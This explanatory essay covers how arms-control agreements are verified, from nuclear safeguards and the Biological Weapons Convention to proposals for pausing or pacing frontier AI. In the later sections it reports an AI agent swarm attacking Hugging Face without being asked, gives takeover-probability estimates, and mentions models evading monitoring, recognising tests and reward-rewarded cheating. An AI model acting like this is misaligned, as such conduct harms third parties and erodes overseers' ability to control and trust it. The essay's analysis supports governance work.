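For example, if a state needs 12 months to build a secret weapon and the others need three months to respond, they must discover the project within nine months. If discoveries occur at a steady rate of 0.1 a month, the chance of at least one in that time is 1 − exp(−0.9), or 59%. Cutting the response time to one month raises the chance to 67%. Keeping the response time at three months but doubling the rate of discovery raises it to 83%.

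The time available to find a violation depends on the smallest violation that would be decisive. Illegal production of CFC-11 went on for about six years before researchers reported it, and governments still had time to act because the damage built up slowly. But a few kilograms of plutonium can change the balance between two countries. The terms of the agreement also matter. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one hidden bomb adds little to a hundred but makes an enormous difference if the other side has none.

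### What nuclear inspectors look for

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, recognises five of them: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspections only partly explain the low number, since many countries had an ally's protection or little wish for a bomb.

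Inspectors use a unit called the significant quantity, which the IAEA safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of material with which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. The glossary also gives estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb. The last column of the table lists the standard goals for detecting a sudden diversion, from an earlier edition of the glossary.

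| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in pure compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

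For plutonium metal, the detection goal is longer than the conversion time it is meant to account for. A state that took the metal the day after an inspection could finish the weapon parts about three weeks before the next monthly inspection. The conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, but they leave out the time to assemble the weapon.

Small quantities are also hard to find in large flows. At full capacity, Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant could separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year. An accounting error of 1% would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors plan their sampling for a 90% chance of detection where they want high assurance and 20% where they accept low assurance. They usually keep the chance of a false alarm to 5% or less, but at 5%, if they tested 200 accounts a year with nothing missing, about ten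 would still appear to be short of material. Inspectors therefore have to investigate before anyone can justify a response, which takes up some of the time available to respond.

Breakout time usually means the time a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, not counting the time to build the bomb itself. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's uranium stock and centrifuges to keep its breakout time at about a year. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran's breakout time was probably less than a week.

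### Material that nobody declared

Checking the nuclear material that a state declares does not reveal a secret factory. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, but the IAEA uncovered its nuclear weapons programme only in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War. The discovery led the agency to look for undeclared material as well as checking what states declare. States can choose to accept an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access.

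For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states with such a protocol in force, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. The second conclusion leaves open the possibility of undeclared material, which ruined confidence in Iraq's case, but it doesn't imply cheating.

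The IAEA detected North Korea's violation early, but other governments failed to stop the country from building a nuclear weapon. The IAEA board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement in 1993 (US Department of Energy, 2021), and the country tested its first weapon in 2006. Over the 13 years between, other governments tried both sanctions and negotiated deals. A goal of detecting violations within one month achieves little if governments can't agree on what to do next.

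### Iran after the bombing

In June 2025 Iran had 440 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, according to the EU. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Weapon-grade uranium is usually about 90% enriched, but most of the work of enriching uranium to that level is done by the time it reaches 60%.

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). By November 2025, inspectors had returned to many of the sites the strikes had missed (IAEA, 2025). A new war broke out on 28 February 2026, and attacks again hit nuclear facilities (Hürriyet Daily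 News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

In the quarter before the IAEA board met in November 2026, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. By then, they had gone 17 months without verifying material for which the standard detection goal is one month. Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

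The inspectors no longer have an unbroken record of where the uranium is, which they call continuity of knowledge. The EU notes that they could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material at several Iranian sites. If Iran had moved some of the uranium to a secret plant in the summer of 2025, the move would already have gone undetected for many times as long as Iran's earlier breakout time. The uranium may instead lie under rubble, and none of this proves that Iran is building a bomb.

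### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, and nearly every state has joined. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. A member that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where five countries have a veto.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of it operated behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised suspicions in 1980 but had no right to send inspectors. In 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat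 scientist, defected to Britain and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

For about 17 years, a treaty with very broad membership did not restrain the most dangerous activity it was meant to cover. The late discovery did not lead to a catastrophe because the Soviet Union never used these weapons in a major attack, but the convention had little to do with that.

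Inspections would help less with biology than with nuclear material. Microbes multiply, so a single vial might be enough for a decisive violation, and a vaccine factory uses much of the same equipment as a weapons factory. Even in Iraq, where United Nations inspectors worked after 1991, most of the biological programme came to light only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute, according to Coe and Vaynman. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets.

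### When openness is itself a danger

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because proving compliance conflicts with keeping military secrets. An inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. If a state reveals too little, the other side can't be sure it is complying, but if it reveals too much, the other side gains an advantage that it may be tempted to use.

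In their model, a state that secretly arms has a chance *λ* of succeeding in each period. Success becomes known at once. If the attempt fails, the other side still detects it with probability *τ*. Either way, the state then loses the reward it was getting for compliance, worth up to *S*. If arming costs *k* and success brings a gain *B*, and one ignores the discounting of later periods, the state complies when

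(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λB* − *k*

With invented values of 10 for the reward, 50 for the gain and 1 for the cost, a state with a 10% chance of success per period complies as long as the chance of detection is at least 33%. If the state gets better at the technology and its chance of success rises to 20%, the chance of detection has to be at least 88% for it to comply.

Now suppose that inspections with a 60% chance of detecting cheating would reveal so much that the other side would prefer to attack. An agreement can work in the first case if the chance of detection is between 33% and 60%, but in the second case no level of openness satisfies both sides. Coe and Vaynman also prove that, in their model, some agreement would always be possible if openness revealed nothing of military value, however tempting it was to cheat.

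Iraq is the main example of how openness can threaten security. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use the information to overthrow the government. The inspections never gave enough reassurance, and the United States invaded in 2003. Saddam also told interrogators that he had not wanted Iran to see how weak Iraq was.

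States have had more success limiting weapons that they can count from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit their largest warships, which spies could observe, but not their armies or air forces. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself. Coe and Vaynman examined only three settings in detail, though the arms races in them account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries.

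Iran's government now makes a related argument, calling routine inspections under continuous attack "irrational" and "materially impracticable", according to Iranian state television (Press TV, *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that no technical obstacle prevents the inspectors from returning. Iran's argument is convenient for a government with something to hide, but a country that expects more bombing also has good reason to conceal where its uranium is.

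### How much monitoring a pause on AI needs

Gan applies the problem to two countries that have agreed to pause AI development, one of them six months ahead of the other. Each country values its survival at 1 and control over the technology at 4, and expects half of that control if both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Cooperation is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, to each country. The same method gives the other payoffs:

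| What happens | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other advances | 0.6 |

A country that discovers cheating will restart its own programme, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. The cheat then gets 1.0 as well. If *q* is the probability that a secret advance is not found in time, cheating is worth 3.2*q* + 1.0(1 − *q*). Cooperation is worth 2.5, so cheating is no better as long as *q* is at most 1.5/2.2, or 68%. Monitoring therefore deters secret advances if it catches at least 32% of them in time.

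Suppose that discoveries arrive at a rate of *m* per month and the response window is *w* months. The chance of escaping detection is exp(−*mw*), so deterrence requires

*m* ≥ 0.383/*w*

With a 12-month window, *m* must be at least 0.032, which means a violation takes 31 months to discover on average. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 times *m*, or 0.86 here. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so both countries are willing to accept the monitoring. In general, cooperation can hold if the monitoring needed to deter cheating lowers each country's payoff by no more than the agreement raises it. In this example, this requires a window of at least 6.89 months.

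With just enough monitoring to deter cheating, a government that misjudges the odds and cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time. Reducing that chance to 10% would take six times as much monitoring and cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. Even at the start of the pause, the price of monitoring would have to fall by about 71% before both countries would pay for that much.

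### Why the window shrinks

During the pause in Gan's model, neither country's AI improves, but computing power still doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts in month 24 therefore does its own research four times as fast as one that starts on the first day. Although the gap between the two countries looks constant, the later the follower starts a secret programme, the less time it needs to reach the leader's level.

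| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Cost of the monitoring needed | Can cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost exceeds the gain of 1.5 after month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but the two countries would no longer be willing to accept the cost. A fixed standard for detection fails for the same reason. If the agreement requires inspectors to discover cheating within a year, they could take ten months to find a violation that began in month 12, which would meet the standard but be too late.

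An agreement could instead tighten its detection standard over time or set an earlier date for restarting development. It could also limit the growth of computing power, because that growth shrinks the window in the model. The table shows how the date changes with Gan's other assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
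| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Countries need two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never |
| The follower is six months behind but has as much computing power | Never |

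The model stops applying at month 31.8 because a party that starts cheating after that would not have time to catch up before the pause is due to end at month 36. Matched safety research makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, which leaves less to gain from cheating. Cheaper monitoring matters most when the two sides are nearly equal. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months, which is too short for an agreement at the basic monitoring price. Halving that price lowers the minimum catch-up time for an agreement to 3.45 months.

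The dates are illustrative, because no evidence determines how much a government values control over AI or what monitoring would cost. Gan also assumes that a country loses its position once its rival overtakes it. In the simulation, a leader that never noticed the cheating and restarted on schedule would still finish first, so if only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain nothing decisive by cheating. Even when an agreement can hold, the countries may still race, since each will race if it expects the other to.

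A greater danger does not necessarily make the agreement easier to enforce. The payoffs above assume a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. When Gan uses the 80% from the simulations instead, a leader that discovers a violation would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart is not credible. Safety research during the pause gradually makes restarting less dangerous, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the basic price, cooperation can then hold only until month 10.4.

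### Checking a limit on AI training

The main proposals for verifying an AI pause resemble nuclear accounting. In the plan Gan examines, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train AI only in audited clusters of chips.

Counting the most advanced AI chips is feasible in principle because very few factories make them, and most come from one Taiwanese company, TSMC. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and check later that it was where its owner claimed. But companies have already sold millions of chips without an international register. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, despite American export controls.

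The chip count might have to be very accurate. In Gan's example, the follower mostly copies the leader, and its own research achieves only as much as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would. A 2% undercount of a stock as large as the leader's could therefore miss enough chips for a secret programme. Better algorithms make the problem harder by reducing the number of chips needed for a given capability.

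Large data centres are easier to find because they use as much electricity as a town and are visible to satellites. Inside, inspectors could measure power use and check how the chips are connected, since training a large model usually requires fast links between thousands of them. But the same chips also serve ordinary customers. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma that states may want to limit a technology's military uses without giving up its valuable civilian ones. A ban on large data centres would be simple to check but extremely expensive, while a rule that allows some uses would require inspectors to find out what the chips are being used for.

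Audited records are meant to provide that information. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the training, and inspectors would rerun randomly chosen parts of the training to see whether they produced the same snapshots. If a developer had falsified 5% of the record, 60 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false part, assuming each check reliably detected falsification. However, the method works only for chips that inspectors know about, so it would miss a secret data centre, just as nuclear accounting missed Iraq's undeclared sites.

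AI data centres also contain trade secrets, customers' data and perhaps military systems. Engineers have suggested devices that would show inspectors only whether a developer had kept to the limit. Both sides would have to trust the device, but the country being inspected would worry that the device was leaking secrets, and the inspectors would worry that the country had tampered with it.

In July 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to verify rules on AI. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. They concluded that states could eventually verify compliance, but engineers had yet to build or thoroughly test some of the technology. The methods that rely on people need the least new engineering, and defectors revealed much about the Soviet and Iraqi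 programmes, though only after years of concealment.

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, had built optional software for customers that could show which country a chip was in. Locating a chip does not reveal what it is computing, and a government that wanted to cheat would not choose to install the software. In November 2026 Gan still considered it an open question whether AI inspections would be technically effective. Rival states have not yet tested such inspections under any agreement.

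## Slowing advanced AI when only some developers take part

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the companies that build the most advanced AI signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They included Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. The signatories warned that AI might soon do much of the research that improves AI, and that its capabilities could then grow beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone down together. They did not ask their employers to slow down, because every company and country was under strong pressure not to do so alone.

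### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further in September and called on companies to slow down. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had also attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. The attack did little economic damage, but Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

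The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals.

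*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose companies include xAI, both responded favourably. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already indicated in January that he would support a pause if every competitor joined.

The US government chose voluntary commitments. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text that President Trump called "morally binding". It provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards (Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei called it "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The vice president praised the administration for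 preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

The White House took steps with China in September towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help the two governments respond faster to an accident, but it does not slow AI development.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also pace development in general and set speed limits to keep AI from taking over the whole job of improving itself. Amodei still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

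### How much time a lead can buy

Because of that fear, Amodei thinks democracies can slow down in the second step by no more than their lead over authoritarian countries.

If the rival keeps a steady pace, it catches up after *L*/(1 − *r*) months, where *L* is the lead in months and *r* is the leader's speed as a fraction of the rival's. A leader seven months ahead loses its lead after 7 months if it stops, 14 if it advances at half speed, and 28 at three-quarters speed. In each case, it makes seven months less progress than it would have at full speed. The leader can spread this delay over a longer period but cannot increase it without falling behind. Results are somewhat more favorable to the leader in Gan's simulations, because a rival that learns by copying slows down when it has less to copy.

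An American company's nearest rival is usually another American company, so a company that slows down alone may have a lead of only a few weeks or months. If all the American companies slow down together, the relevant lead is their lead over China. An agreement among them can therefore give each company more time, even if China never signs it.

Export controls on chips are meant to extend that lead, and Amodei wants to keep them while seeking cooperation with China. The two aims conflict to some extent, because China may be reluctant to accept inspections from countries that are trying to keep it behind.

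Some critics think even a short slowdown is too risky. Leavy (2026) makes this case in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Sacks has long described AI as a race that the United States must win, and in June 2025 he said China was only three to six months behind. The objection does not apply directly to a slowdown shorter than the lead, but a government could easily overestimate its lead. Suppose it believes the lead is seven months and plans 14 months at half speed. If the lead is really three months, a rival working at full speed will finish that period four months ahead.

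Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions whether democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a lead refers to, how large it must be and how long it must last. A slightly better model does not obviously bring military domination, which also depends on manufacturing, energy, alliances and other factors. Democracies could safely slow down by more than their lead if being overtaken for a few months would do little harm, but they could not safely use up even the whole lead if the first country to finish could dominate all the others.

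### How large the lead is

The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research institute Epoch AI, combines many tests of AI models into a single score. On this index, Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of about seven months between 2023 and the start of 2026, with the gap ranging from about four to 14 months. The strongest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are now Chinese, so they trail the best American models by a similar amount. Developers who later sign an agreement cannot recall models that people have already downloaded.

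These comparisons use released models. Peter Wildeford, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026), points out that companies also have stronger models they have not released. The true gap could therefore be wider or narrower than the public one, depending on how strong each side's unreleased models are.

The difference in computing power is much larger. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China about 15%. Their data covered only 10% to 20% of the world total, so the true shares could be different if China has secret or unreported facilities. But even if the shares are right, a fivefold advantage in computing power has produced a lead of only months.

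This is partly because developers can copy stronger models. In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, which costs far less than working out how to produce them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Ideas also spread through published research and employees who change jobs.

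Companies could protect their lead by keeping their best models private for longer. Other developers would have less to copy, but customers would go without the benefits, and the leaders would be hiding their progress from one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain.

### Who would have to agree

The proposals differ in who slows down and in how they deal with everyone else.

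| Who slows down | Main outsiders | What success requires |
|---|---|---|
| One company | All its competitors | A lead over the next company and the will to spend it on safety |
| American companies | Chinese developers and users of open-weight models | A law, or permission for competitors to coordinate |
| Democracies | China and other authoritarian states | Common rules and effective export controls |
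| The United States and China | Developers elsewhere, with far less computing power | Inspections that both governments trust |
| Middle powers | The United States and China, at least initially | Enough influence over trade and chips to bring them in |
| Nearly every country | A few holdouts and hidden projects | Control of chips and research, and action against holdouts |

Anthropic said in June that it would slow or pause only if competitors at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would merely change who leads, Tom's Hardware reported. But Amodei thinks a single company can influence the others by example. When new recruits tell the companies they turned down that a safety practice drew them to Anthropic, those companies tend to become more interested in it. This may well spread practices that require little sacrifice. A practice that means giving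 up a lead is less likely to spread, since a competitor gains the most by not copying it.

American companies control most advanced AI development, but competition law can forbid them to agree on how fast to develop their products. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. A federal law could solve this problem and bind companies that refused to join. Extending the rules to other democracies would stop American companies from moving their dangerous work to a friendly country, and would bring in the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan, which are essential to making advanced chips.

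By 2025 estimates of computing power, an agreement among American developers would cover about three-quarters of AI activity, and one that also included China would cover about nine-tenths. But the American agreement may at first cover a much larger share of the danger, and that share may then fall. Suppose that only systems more advanced than today's best are dangerous, that American companies are about to build them and would create a 10% annual risk of catastrophe, and that Chinese developers are seven months behind. If the American companies stop, they remove all of the risk for seven months, which avoids about a 6% chance of catastrophe. After that, Chinese developers bring the danger back. The delay prevents a catastrophe only if people use the time to make the later systems safer or to persuade China to join.

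A deal between the United States and China would remove this deadline if developers elsewhere stayed far enough behind. The AI Futures Project calls its proposal for such a deal Plan A. Its main requirement is mutual verification, because otherwise either government could secretly catch up or pull ahead during a pause.

Middle powers might be able to start without either superpower. In 2025, Alex Amadori and colleagues described how a coalition of these countries could try to prevent anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. The coalition would at first cover almost none of the world's advanced AI development, and would rely on economic pressure that increased as more countries joined. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions worked in a similar way, but CFCs were a small part of world commerce. Trade restrictions alone are unlikely to make either superpower give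 up a technology it considers vital to its security. A threat to withhold chip-making machines would be more serious, because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. But ASML depends on American components, and the United States could retaliate.

The broadest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft agreement, which the United States and China would lead, to prevent anyone from building superintelligence prematurely. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations,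 so an unmonitored group of chips that size could not break the limit quickly. The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods and allow members to act against countries that develop dangerous AI outside it.

### How much each level of effort might achieve

In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated how likely an AI takeover would be under different levels of political will.

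| Level of political will | Chance of AI takeover |
|---|---|
| A strong international agreement allows around ten years of slower development | 7% |
| The US government makes time for safety a top priority and secures one to three years | 13% |
| The leading company spends much of a lead of two to nine months on safety | 20% |
| The leading company mostly races, but 10 to 30 employees do serious safety work with about 3% of its computing power | 45% |
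| Almost nobody at the leading company takes the danger seriously | 75% |

These estimates are one researcher's judgements, and nobody can check them against experience. If they are roughly right, partial efforts greatly reduce the risk. The first 55 percentage points of the reduction, from 75% to 20%, come from what happens inside the leading company. A serious national effort and a strong international agreement remove another 13 points.

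Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the middle rows because they expect a few extra months of safety work on current methods to make hardly any difference. On this view, a partial agreement is valuable mainly if it leads to a complete one, and it could do harm by convincing governments that they had dealt with the problem.

The disagreement over partial coordination is mostly about how hard the safety problem is. If careful people can solve most of it within a few months by studying nearly finished systems, a coalition needs only a short lead. If the solution takes decades, even a two-year lead is far too short, and the coalition has to include everyone who could build the system in the meantime. The two views also differ on whether it is worse for a government to underestimate the problem, when it might use up its whole lead and still be unprepared, or to overestimate it, when it might reject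 a modest agreement that would have been enough.

### Limits that wear away

Governments have often tried to identify dangerous AI by how much computing power developers use to train it. California's SB 53, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Inspectors can estimate this number from the chips used and the training time, without testing the model. But a fixed limit becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because developers can build equally capable systems with less computing power.

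Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Ho and colleagues later estimated that efficiency increased about sixfold a year. If efficiency increases by a factor of *a* each year, a system that first needed *C* operations needs *C*/*a*^*t* after *t* years.

| Years later | Operations needed if efficiency doubles every eight months | Operations needed if efficiency rises sixfold a year |
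|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations is a hundredth of California's threshold. If efficiency kept rising sixfold a year, then in about two years and seven months a developer could build a system that now takes 10^26 operations without exceeding MIRI's limit. At the slower rate, this would take almost four and a half years. That is why the draft also restricts research on algorithms, which is much harder to monitor than a data centre because it needs fewer people and chips.

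Even the highest threshold, 10^26 training operations, could already miss several of the most advanced models it is meant to stop. Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that outsiders had typically overestimated the number of operations.

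### A limit based on prediction

OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit in November. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a short piece of text such as part of a word. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. If the model gives the correct tokens in a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*

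Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of about 0.69, and at 41% its loss would be about 0.9. Loss is also called log-perplexity, because perplexity is exp(loss).

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most new abilities come from better prediction, including abilities that nobody thought to test for. Loss, which measures prediction error, could therefore give companies a common measure of progress however they achieved it. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though they would help competitors judge its position. Based on recent progress, Pachocki expects that when loss falls to roughly 0.68 to 0.70, models will gain further transformative capabilities, become harder to audit, and be more likely to notice that they are being tested.

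Companies would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to exceed the first limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a replacement for monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Further limits and milestones would follow. Each pause would end only after progress in safety, which avoids the weakness of a fixed-length pause that expires with nothing solved.

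Published figures suggest that the first limit could be close. OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. A fall from 0.876, the loss of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, to 0.70 would take eight years at the earlier rate and less than 14 months at the recent one. The change of pace may be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

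Loss is harder to compare between companies than between one company's models over time. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each giving it a total log-probability of −90. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 140, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.64, so the second appears to have passed a limit of 0.68 although it predicts no better. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would remove this difference, but companies would then have to keep the text out of their training data.

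### What a limit on loss would miss

Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and explaining why loss should not be the only limit. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and can greatly improve its abilities without changing its pretraining loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's reply, lists these figures for four of OpenAI's models. The last column is a score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

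| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 was much more capable. Three Anthropic models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Companies could also change their loss without changing what matters, for example by altering the mixture of training data or the format of the test. A strict limit on loss would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Training that rewards results can also reward cheating that goes unnoticed. A limit on one method could therefore move dangerous work to another method inside the coalition, much as leakage moves it to outsiders.

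Kaplan's alternative is to combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic also intends to share data with OpenAI and others. Kaplan's measures relate more directly to the danger than loss does, but several of them require a finished model and tests that it cannot recognise or deliberately fail. Developers can measure loss during pretraining, so it could serve as an early warning even if other measures set the final limit.

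### Who checks the companies

All of these limits depend on someone outside the company seeing the measurements. Amodei compares evaluators embedded in AI companies to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf objects that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to and can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects evaluators without that government backing to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the misleading accounts of the energy company Enron.

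Pay also makes it harder for evaluators to stay independent. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much for similar work, many will eventually apply to the company they are evaluating. But they will have a reason to keep the company's funders happy if those funders pay them enough to match Anthropic's salaries. Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw.

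METR's record answers part of this criticism by showing that an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill can still criticise it in public. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a risk report by Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR still agreed, on other evidence, that the catastrophic risk from the model was very low. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

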